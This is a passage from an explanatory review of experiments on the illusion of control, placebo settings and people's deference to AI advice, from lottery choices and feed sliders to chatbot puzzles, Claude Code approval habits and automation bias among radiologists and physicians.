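In the first experiment, participants chose or received three numbers from 1 to 6 and won 20 cents if a computer drew one of them. Those who chose rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 9, and those who were given numbers rated theirs at 5.45. In the third experiment, participants could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice still made no significant difference when the researchers used a picture of a roulette wheel, made the odds hard to calculate or left them unknown. Choosing one of several identical-looking chocolates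 also made no difference to how much people expected to enjoy it. In the laboratory version of the chocolate experiment, the researchers let 152 other people decide whether to pick a chocolate or have one picked at random, and only 31% wanted to pick.

Klusowski and colleagues ran another lottery to check whether the questions and bets behind these results were too crude to detect a feeling of control. When each of the six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, so choosing well helped, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20 cents. Choosing had a detectable effect on bets only when it gave participants actual control.

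A small effect appeared only when the researchers asked people to estimate the chance, in percent, that their box contained a prize.

| Lottery | True chance | Average estimate by choosers | Average estimate by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 50% | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| Three boxes | 33.3% | 35.6% | 32.1% |
| Four boxes | 25% | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Three boxes, with a statement that all had an equal chance | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.7% |

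The differences came from a minority of participants. In each of these experiments, between 76% and 85% judged their own box's chance correctly.

Klusowski and colleagues think the minority had odd beliefs about the boxes before choosing. Suppose 30 of 100 people believe that the middle box of three has a 50% chance and the others 25% each, while the other 70 people know that the chances are equal. If everyone chooses, those 30 take the middle box, and the average estimate is

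0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 33.3% = 38.3%

If the experimenter hands out the boxes at random, the 30 people get the middle box only a third of the time, and the average estimate is 33.3%. The choosers look overconfident by five percentage points, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs.

The last two experiments tested this by asking some people to estimate the chances before they had a box. Between a quarter and a third of them already thought the chances were unequal, though the researchers had told them otherwise. If choosing creates an illusion, people should give their favourite box a higher chance after choosing it. In the first of these experiments, the average estimate for the favourite box was 39.9% before anyone had a box, 38.4% after choosing it and 39.7% after receiving one at random. In the second, the figures were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%.

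This explanation does not account for every result. In the first three-box experiment, people who received a box at random and rated all three gave their own box an average chance of only 30.4%. With random assignment, the average should have been close to 33.3%, whatever people already believed about the boxes. Perhaps some of them distrusted the computer's choice. That would also make choosers look more confident by comparison, even if choosing gave them no illusion of control.

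Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but wonder whether Klusowski and colleagues are attacking a straw man. Real lottery players choose birthdays, or avoid 1-2-3-4-5-6, because they already believe that some numbers are special. Clark and Wohl read Langer as saying that choice is one of many things that can strengthen a belief that a game involves more than chance. Klusowski and colleagues say they did not test other possible causes, such as active involvement and familiarity. Their participants made a single choice and saw no run of successes that they could credit to themselves, so the results are compatible with those of the button experiments.

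For tools, this means a menu of equivalent options is unlikely to make most users overconfident, though it may give a few users a way to act on mistaken beliefs they already hold.

### Buttons and settings that do nothing

A placebo control is a button, slider or setting that does not have its stated effect. Smithsonian Magazine's examples include office thermostats and the buttons at many pedestrian crossings, which New York City deactivated long ago. Clark and Wohl say that most people in a hurry would press a lift's "door close" button repeatedly even if they knew it did not work.

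Pressing such a button is poor evidence of an illusion of control. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that it works may still press it, because pressing it takes almost no effort. In Clark and Wohl's example, the person even knows that the button does not work.

Slot machines are a better example. Some have a "stopper" button that seems to brake the spinning reels, although the machine has already determined the result. Clark and Wohl write that many gamblers who win after pressing it feel strongly that they caused the win. This fits the control heuristic, since a gambler presses the button wanting a win and sometimes sees one immediately. Other machines let players bet on more lines at once, which makes small wins more frequent without changing the average share of the stakes that the machine pays back. Players do control how often they win, and may mistake this for control over how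 much they will lose.

A placebo control can also affect how people feel physically. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air containing extra carbon dioxide, which can cause anxiety. Those who believed they could reduce the carbon dioxide by turning a dial reported less anxiety and fewer panic symptoms, even though the dial did nothing.

*The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often took responsibility for the mismatch, even with settings that worked at random. This self-blame is arguably better evidence of an illusion than their satisfaction, since people who blame themselves for a result must think they influenced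 it. But when the researchers studied people's own feeds, using the existing settings had little effect on satisfaction.

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, repeated part of this work and asked people directly how much control they felt. In the main experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, and others had an identical slider that showed a random portion of the feed. A third group had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The rest had no setting and saw the posts in either chronological or random order.

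In the 2018 study, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest estimated difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, between people with the working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. The placebo slider's effect was therefore even smaller.

The researchers also tested four possible reasons why a placebo setting might please people.

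| Proposed mechanism | Prediction | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the setting to improve the feed | Those who use a slider feel more in control, and so more satisfied | Some support |
| People have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction | Those who click the swap button feel more satisfied | Little or no support |
| People value having a setting available | Those who have a slider feel more in control and more satisfied, even if they don't use it | Little or no support |
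| People like the variety of a shuffled feed | Shuffling raises satisfaction without any setting | Little or no support |

Only the explanation based on expectations remains, and the evidence for it is modest. About 28% of the people with a placebo slider used it. The researchers estimate that using it raised the chance of giving a high rating for control from 8% to 12%, but the range of plausible values just included no effect. People chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have been more inclined to feel in control anyway, though the researchers adjusted for some of these differences. They did not measure expectations, because asking about them can strengthen their effect.

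In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people with a slider reported more control even if they had not touched it, but they were no more satisfied with the feed. Hsu and colleagues suggest that by "control", people who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used it meant that they had changed it. A doctor who has never used their veto over a machine's decisions could likewise feel in control without believing that they had influenced any of them.

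The effect may have been larger in 2018 because the broken slider was still useful. The original feed showed only 10 posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, even if they were random. In the later study, people could see more posts just by scrolling. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the original slider gave people some actual control, though not the kind it appeared to offer.

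### Help that feels like skill

The clearest evidence that a machine can create an illusion of control comes from tasks in which it corrects people's actions as they make them. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with the left and right keys. The dot responded to every key press in one condition, while in the other the computer ignored wrong key presses, so the dot could not move away from the square. People performed better with this help and felt more control over the dot.

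People had less control over the dot with assistance. Without it, the dot obeyed every command, so pressing the wrong key sent it the wrong way. With assistance, a dot heading for the square kept going whichever key the person pressed. People felt more control as their actual control fell, which is what an illusion of control would look like. The effect does not seem to depend on hiding the assistance. Ueda and colleagues describe a later experiment by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people still felt more control with assistance after the researchers had told them about it.

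Success alone may make people feel more control. In *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018) had people steer a dot around obstacles to a target that changed unpredictably between white and blue. A trial succeeded or failed depending on the target's colour when the dot arrived, so people did almost the same things in both cases. They still reported more control over the dot when they had succeeded. The result came after they had finished steering, so it must have changed their judgement of what they had already done.

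Ueda and colleagues tested how much of the work a machine can take over before people stop feeling in control. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side and kept changing its width. The computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed share:

error on the screen = (1 − level of assistance) × participant's own error

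With 90% assistance, a participant who would have been 100 pixels off saw the cursor only 10 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor followed the centre perfectly and the joystick had no effect. At two negative levels, the computer made errors larger.

The researchers did not tell participants about the assistance, and they designed the task to hide it. The cursor was invisible for the first five seconds of each trial so that participants would not see it move before they moved the joystick. It also disappeared if they stopped moving the joystick for more than a second, so they had to keep moving it even when it had no effect. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much control they felt they had over the cursor.

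Thirty people took part in the first experiment and 30 others in the second. Both groups also did the task without assistance as a baseline.

| Level of assistance | Experiment | Felt control compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | First | Lower |
| −33% | First | No significant difference |
| 33% | First | Higher |
| 66% | First | No significant difference |
| 80% | Second | No significant difference |
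| 85% | Second | No significant difference |
| 90% | Second | No significant difference |
| 95% | Second | Lower |
| 100% | Both | Lower |

Ueda and colleagues conclude from this that automation increased the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeded 90%. But 33% was the only level that raised ratings significantly above those for no assistance. Ratings for 33% and 66% did not differ significantly, though both were higher than ratings for either level of obstruction. In the second experiment, ratings for 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from one another. All three were higher than the rating for 95%, which was higher than the rating for 100%.

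People's ratings of their control did not fall as the computer took over most of the work. At 90% assistance, moving the joystick had only a tenth of its usual effect on the cursor, but people felt about as much control as they did with no assistance. A study of 30 people could have missed a small drop, but a drop anywhere near as large as their loss of actual control should have been obvious.

Felt control eventually fell as assistance increased. Ueda and colleagues explain this with the theory that the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares it with what happens. A small mismatch is easy to overlook, especially if the task is going well. But with 95% assistance, the cursor followed the bar so much better than people's own movements would have that they could no longer credit themselves with the result. With complete automation, people thought their performance was excellent,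 but their ratings of control did not differ significantly from those they gave when the computer made their errors 66% larger.

The 90% threshold may not apply to other tools. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that people might keep feeling in control at even higher levels of automation if they cannot easily predict what a machine should do, as with a tanker that responds slowly. Each trial in their experiment lasted less than 17 seconds, so people had little time to learn what the joystick was really doing.

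In Berberian's flight simulator, by contrast, people felt less agency with each step the software took over. They could see which steps they were no longer doing, while Ueda's participants kept moving the joystick throughout. This may explain the different results, although the experiments also differed in many other ways.

### Believing in an AI that does nothing

Some experiments have tested whether people are affected by the mere belief that an AI system is helping them. Researchers often cite these experiments alongside studies of placebo controls, but the experiments did not measure how much control people felt they had.

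Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words. They told some participants that software would adjust the puzzles' difficulty to help them perform well, either by responding to their errors or by using AI to judge their stress from a webcam. In fact, nothing adjusted the difficulty. The researchers measured how well people expected to do, how well they thought they had done, how many puzzles they solved and how hard they found the work.

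In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 255 people, those who thought the software was responding to their errors expected to do better than those with no system, and afterwards rated their performance higher. People who thought an AI was monitoring their stress showed no significant difference on either measure. Neither system significantly affected how many puzzles people solved.

In the second experiment, each of the 75 people in the analysis attempted 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with the AI and 21 without it, but solved about 24 (61%) in both conditions. On average, their predictions were almost exactly right with the AI and too low without it. They wrongly expected the AI to help, but this did not make them overestimate how many puzzles they would solve.

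In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) used a similar deception to study risk-taking. They fitted participants with a cap that recorded brain activity and told them that an AI was using the recordings to play inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking. It played no sounds. Participants then played a card game in which most cards won points and a few lost many more. They briefly saw all the cards face up, and then the computer shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. Each participant played once with the supposed help and once without it.

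The researchers measured how many points people expected to score, and they measured risk-taking by how many cards people turned over. In the data from 27 participants, those who expected more from the supposed help took more risks. The evidence that they still believed in it afterwards is weaker. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the help from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the average ratings with 3 rather than with the scale's midpoint, 4. Agreement that the help had improved their performance averaged 4.11, barely above the midpoint, and agreement that it had improved their cognitive abilities averaged 3.93.

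People who turned over more cards may have thought they could tell where the losing ones were. That would have been an illusion of control, because the computer had fixed in advance whether each round would end in a win or a loss. But they may instead have felt luckier or more willing to gamble. Villa and colleagues did not ask how much people thought their choices determined the result. Their experiment and those of Kosch and colleagues show that a description of a machine can change what people expect from it. People could then rely on the machine too much because they overestimate its abilities, rather than their own control.

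### Which tools produce the illusion

Tools are most likely to create an illusion of control when they improve the result of an action while the person is still performing it. Because the person is still steering, they have little way to tell whether they or the tool caused the improvement. Buttons can also create the illusion if a wanted result often follows a press for other reasons, though many people are not fooled. A choice between equivalent options has little or no effect on the illusion on its own, and a setting whose effects are hard to check seems to strengthen it only slightly. People tend to feel less control when they can see that a machine has taken over a step.

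These differences make it risky to apply results from one kind of tool to another. Holding the wheel of a car that helps with the steering is fairly similar to the joystick task, although the driver usually knows about the help. Approving a computer's diagnosis is quite different. If the diagnoses are nearly always right, a doctor will see many approvals followed by good results and, according to the control heuristic, may start to take credit for them. But the doctor may not learn how a patient fared until weeks later, if at all, which should weaken the illusion. None of these experiments had people approve a tool's decisions, so they don't show whether an approval button makes people feel more control than they have.

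## Whether a stronger feeling of control raises or lowers deference

Researchers need to measure felt control and reliance in the same people to find out whether feeling in control makes people accept more or fewer of a machine's errors. Most studies that measure a feeling alongside reliance have chosen a different one, such as people's confidence in their answers, their trust in the machine, or their sense of how much time passed between pressing a key and hearing a sound.

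A person can have some of these feelings without the others. A student who copies an answer from a clever classmate may trust the classmate and be confident that the answer is right, while knowing that they didn't work it out themselves.

### Confidence in a chatbot's answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a pen and a notebook cost $2.20 together, the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, and the task is to find the price of the pen. Many people answer 20 cents, but the pen costs 10 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked and were free to give any answer. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

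The combined analysis of three experiments covers 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at a puzzle. In the first, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong. People opened it for only about half of the puzzles. If it made no difference to the others, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people used it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

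In the paper's first experiment, people followed the chatbot on 79.8% of the puzzles on which they consulted it and it was wrong. Across all the experiments, they followed it on 73.2% of such puzzles, rejected its answer and found the right one on 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong on 7.1%. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* gives the figure from the first experiment, rounded to 80%, while Kyle Orland's article for Ars Technica, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, gives the 73.2% from all the experiments.

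Neither figure means that people accept most of the wrong answers an AI could give them. In the first experiment, people often didn't ask the chatbot, so they followed it on about 42% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready. Some who did ask would have made the same mistake anyway, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of themselves. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm.

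People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Those who happened to face more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

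Confidence in an answer is different from a feeling of control. People's confidence may have risen because they thought they were still doing the reasoning, or because they thought the chatbot was good at puzzles. Shaw and Nave suggest that people may come to believe that an AI's reasoning is their own, which would be an illusion of control, but they didn't ask participants how far the answers were their own work. Participants also rated their confidence after answering, so it may have resulted from using the chatbot rather than led them to follow it.

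Trust predicted deference more directly. In the first experiment, people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, enough to raise a rate of 80% to about 93%. But people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so having just relied on the chatbot may have affected their responses. People may also trust a chatbot for different reasons, such as feeling able to overrule it or thinking it seldom needs overruling.

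### What payment and feedback changed

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

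This improvement supports the view that people check when checking seems worthwhile. Participants received payment and feedback together, so they may have tried harder for the money or learned from the feedback that the chatbot often made mistakes. Everyone could already reject any answer, so greater actual control cannot explain the improvement. Their feeling of control might have changed, but nobody measured it.

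Even with payment and feedback, people got 45.5% of puzzles right when they could use a chatbot that gave wrong answers, compared with 64.2% on the puzzle they had to do without it.

A time limit affected deference less than one might expect if people defer to save effort. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, and people with unlimited time followed 74.6%. But consulting the chatbot also takes time, which may have discouraged people in a hurry from using it. The combined analysis found that time pressure made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to reject it and find the right one, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.044).

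### Correcting a system that does not learn

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) varied how much influence people thought they had over a system by telling some of them that it was learning from their corrections when it was not.

In their first experiment, 107 participants reviewed 90 images in three rounds. A supposed AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces in each image. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes. In both groups, the researchers told some people that the system would use their feedback to update itself between rounds, and told the rest that the feedback was for quality control. The researchers had actually prepared all the results in advance, and 80% were right in every round.

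For people who believed the system was learning, giving feedback was a placebo control. This had no significant effect on how accurate they thought the system was, how they thought it had changed, or how much they trusted it. People who redrew the boxes viewed the system's change more negatively than people who only marked results. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting an error by hand makes it easier to remember.

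The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the classification, and some also edited the list of five words that had influenced it most. The software was again right 80% of the time. The kind of feedback made no significant difference to trust or to estimates of accuracy. People thought the software was becoming more accurate, whereas those looking at faces had thought the system was becoming less so.

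According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust when there was an objectively right answer, but not when the feedback was partly subjective. The detailed results do not support this, since trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups in any of the three experiments. An earlier study by the same researchers did find lower trust among people who gave feedback on faces, and the first of the three experiments reused some of that study's data. It is therefore uncertain whether the effect depends on the task. The researchers also never compared the two tasks within one experiment, and the tasks differed in other ways besides how subjective the feedback was.

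The first experiment provides no evidence that believing one influences a machine increases trust in it. But the belief may have been too weak to have much effect. On average, people who were told that the system would learn rated their agreement that it used their feedback correctly at 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deference, because the participants' job was to find errors. The researchers excluded anyone who correctly judged less than 75% of either the system's errors or its right results. This was a sensible way to remove careless participants, but it also removed the people most likely to let errors through.

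### Less reliable help and the sense of agency

How much control people feel might depend on how good the machine is. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) tested this in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, using a computer that was worse than the participants at a task, about as good, or better. The 34 people in the analysis each watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed a key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the direction themselves, and on others they had to press the key the computer had chosen. On half of the trials, the computer displayed how confident it was.

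Like Berberian's flight simulator study, this experiment measured participants' sense of agency by how short a delay seemed to them. The delay here was between each key press and a sound. When the computer chose, participants also rated how much they agreed with its choice on a scale from 1 to 8.

| Computer's reliability | Average underestimate of the delay (milliseconds) | Average agreement with its choices |
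|---|---|---|
| Low | 159 | 4.94 |
| Medium | 146 | 5.65 |
| High | 127 | 6.28 |

As the computer became more reliable, people's sense of agency seemed to weaken and they agreed with it more often. They also rated the more reliable computer as more useful. Reliability could have caused both changes separately, so they don't show that people defer because they lose the feeling of control. A more reliable computer lets people concentrate less, which could weaken their sense of agency, and it gives them more reason to agree. For example, someone who agrees with a computer only when it is right will agree more often with one that is right 90% of the time than with one that is right 60% of the time.

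The time estimates may not have measured felt control. Vantrepotte and colleagues interpret them partly as a sign of how much mental effort people put into the task. They did not ask people how much control they felt, because answering could have influenced the ratings of the computer. When the computer did not display its confidence, people underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds if it had chosen for them and by 121 milliseconds if they had chosen for themselves. If the underestimate reflected felt control, it should have been larger when people chose for themselves.

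But people's feeling of control and their acceptance rose together when a display showed them what a machine was about to do, so the link between the two depends on what the experimenter changes. None of these results shows how readily people accept a wrong decision. On trials where the computer chose, participants had to carry out its decision even if they disagreed.

### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

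In ordinary use, people can change how they supervise a tool as they get to know it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on people using its coding tool, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the period from when the tool starts working until it stops.)

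Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. This could improve supervision. In the company's test, testers who were asked to approve a planted dangerous command rarely caught it, so a user who saves their attention for important moments might catch more.

Interruptions could also rise while supervision gets worse. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by rejecting it, but a user who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user rejects 6 requests and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user rejects 1 and interrupts 9 times. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but steps in 10 times in total, compared with the new user's 11.

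Other factors could produce the same pattern. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the tool's default settings steered new users towards approving each action. People who were unhappy with the tool may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The figures predate August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing most approval requests with automatic checks.

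Users do not always interrupt because they have caught an error. Anthropic used its Claude model to classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the tool was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. If 10 of 100 turns contain serious errors, a user who interrupts 9 turns might catch 9 of those errors or none.

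The rise in auto-approval would matter less if people used it mainly for work that is easy to undo. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found that people's wish for control varies considerably between tasks. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

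Students trusted the agent least (3.10) and most wanted to approve its actions (4.65) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor. They did not react the same way when it checked which version of an assignment to submit, although Pochampally and colleagues considered a mistake there more serious. The researchers think the students were reacting to an action that they couldn't undo and that someone else would see. Students were sometimes unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them its plan, even when they thought the result was good.

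Such users might let an agent search their files freely but insist on approving its emails. Anthropic's figures for auto-approval count whole sessions, so they cannot show whether experienced users are selective this way. Neither study measured how much control people felt they had, or what share of the machine's errors they accepted.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A better test would change how much control people think they have while keeping the machine's accuracy the same. Suppose people decide 200 insurance claims with advice from a program that is wrong on 20 of them. For any claim, they can open a file that settles it, so they could catch every error. Before each batch, they move a slider to show which kind of evidence they think matters most.

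Researchers would vary both what the slider does and what people believe it does.

| | Slider changes the program's advice | Slider does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People think it changes the advice | Real control | Placebo control |
| People think it only records their opinion | Hidden control | No control |

A working slider would normally change the program's accuracy. To prevent this, the researchers could design the program so that the slider changes which claims the program gets wrong but not how many. They could also show the advice each working slider produces to someone whose slider does nothing, so that both people see the same errors.

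People would rate how much their own choices determined the results. The researchers would count how many of the 20 errors people accepted, how much of the correct advice they rejected and how many files they opened. The researchers would also need to ask how often people thought the program was wrong, because people who think they have tuned a program may expect it to be more accurate and rely on it more for that reason alone.

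The slider would test the two accounts that depend on felt control. Testing the other two would also require changing the job. In the basic version, people would have too little time to open most files, a manager could overrule their rejections, and they would earn nothing extra for accuracy. The researchers could add only a bonus for catching errors, or give people enough time and the final say but no bonus.

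| Account of why people defer | People think the slider works | Bonus, but little time and no final say | Enough time and the final say, but no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| They feel in control | Accept more errors | Little change | Accept more errors, if they feel more in control |
| They have lost the feeling of control | Accept fewer errors | Little change | Accept fewer errors, if they feel more in control |
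| Checking seems not to pay | No change, if they think the program equally accurate | Accept fewer errors | Little change, if checking still seems not worth the effort |
| They have control in name only | No change | Little change | Accept far fewer errors |

More than one account could be right. If believing that the slider worked raised the share of errors people accepted by five percentage points, and the chance to earn a bonus lowered it by 20, felt control would matter but payment would matter more. If the slider did not change people's ratings of felt control, the experiment would not have tested either of the first two accounts.

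Such an experiment would need about 400 people who thought the slider worked and 400 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, if the share of errors that people accept has a standard deviation of 25 points. With 107 people, as in the first experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, the difference would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection.

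That experiment is still the closest of those described here to a test of this question. It gave some people a placebo control, kept the system's accuracy fixed and included known errors. Hsu and colleagues' slider experiments measured felt control but gave participants no advice to accept or reject. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments did involve advice, but they didn't measure how much control participants felt.

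*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023) tested belief in an AI's help, as Kosch and colleagues did. People performed better and responded faster with a fake AI even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. People may also not believe what researchers tell them about a slider, so a small trial should first check that the instructions change how much control people feel.

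Honeycutt and colleagues' design could cover much of this experiment if researchers added a version of the system that actually responds to feedback without becoming more accurate, a rating of how much control people feel, and a task in which people use the system's results to make their own decisions.

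## Deference to machines in health care

Doctors can miss a cancer by following a machine's wrong advice or by rejecting its correct advice. Experiments with planted errors measure only the first danger, and they show that clinicians often follow wrong advice. Trials in clinics show that patients can still be better off when their doctors use a good tool.

### Wrong advice about scans

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* how 27 radiologists responded to an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The system was fake, and the researchers chose its suggestions. For each of 50 mammograms, the radiologists saw the system's suggestion and then chose a standard category for how suspicious the mammogram looked. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

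| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than more experienced ones to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, that kind of error leads to needless tests rather than missed cancers.

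The table compares accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice. Right suggestions probably raised the first column above what the radiologists would have scored without advice, so the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong ones. The system was also wrong far more often than a real product would be. It erred in 12 of 40 cases, which lowered the inexperienced radiologists' overall accuracy by about 18 percentage points (0.3 × 59.9) compared with a system that was always right. If a system that erred once in 100 cases misled them just as easily, the loss would be 0.6 points, though people may be less alert to errors that rare.

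Two smaller studies do include readings without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false markings, they did so in 7. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

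Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes the other study, in which 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cases without AI. Readers can therefore miss more cancers when the AI fails to prompt them than when they work without it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study does not measure how often this happens in screening.

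The very experienced readers did much better with false aneurysm markings than with wrong mammogram categories. With so few readers, this could be chance, but it may also be because markings are easier to check. A marking points to one place, which a reader who knows what an aneurysm looks like can examine in seconds, while checking a category means judging the whole mammogram again. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI seems to help doctors more with finding things in images than with diagnosis, though nobody has tested it directly.

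### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors now also consult language models, which give a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

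Physicians who received the original recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the model, so some physicians never saw the errors.

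The trial shows that altered advice could still mislead these physicians after training. It cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group working without the model, so the physicians given altered advice may have done better or worse than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy below the level without AI, which suggests that wrong advice can do net harm.

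Studies that plant errors show what harm wrong advice can do, but not how that harm compares with the benefit of right advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's own errors rather than planted ones. It tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from a language model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 physicians improving and one getting worse.

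The reported figures make it possible to work out what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In this study, physicians lost more by resisting the model's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer 17 times, but 61 times they kept a wrong answer, or chose another wrong one, when the model was right. If they had accepted every answer the model gave, they would have got 644 questions right (87.5%) instead of 608.

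That does not justify always following the system. The questions came from existing benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training. When Chanda and colleagues tested a version of the system on recent case reports that the model could not have seen, it answered 62.2% correctly. Those questions had no answer options, which made them harder but also closer to real practice.

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong, physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When the model was right, perceived support helped, raising the share of mistaken physicians who accepted its answer from 34% to 77%.

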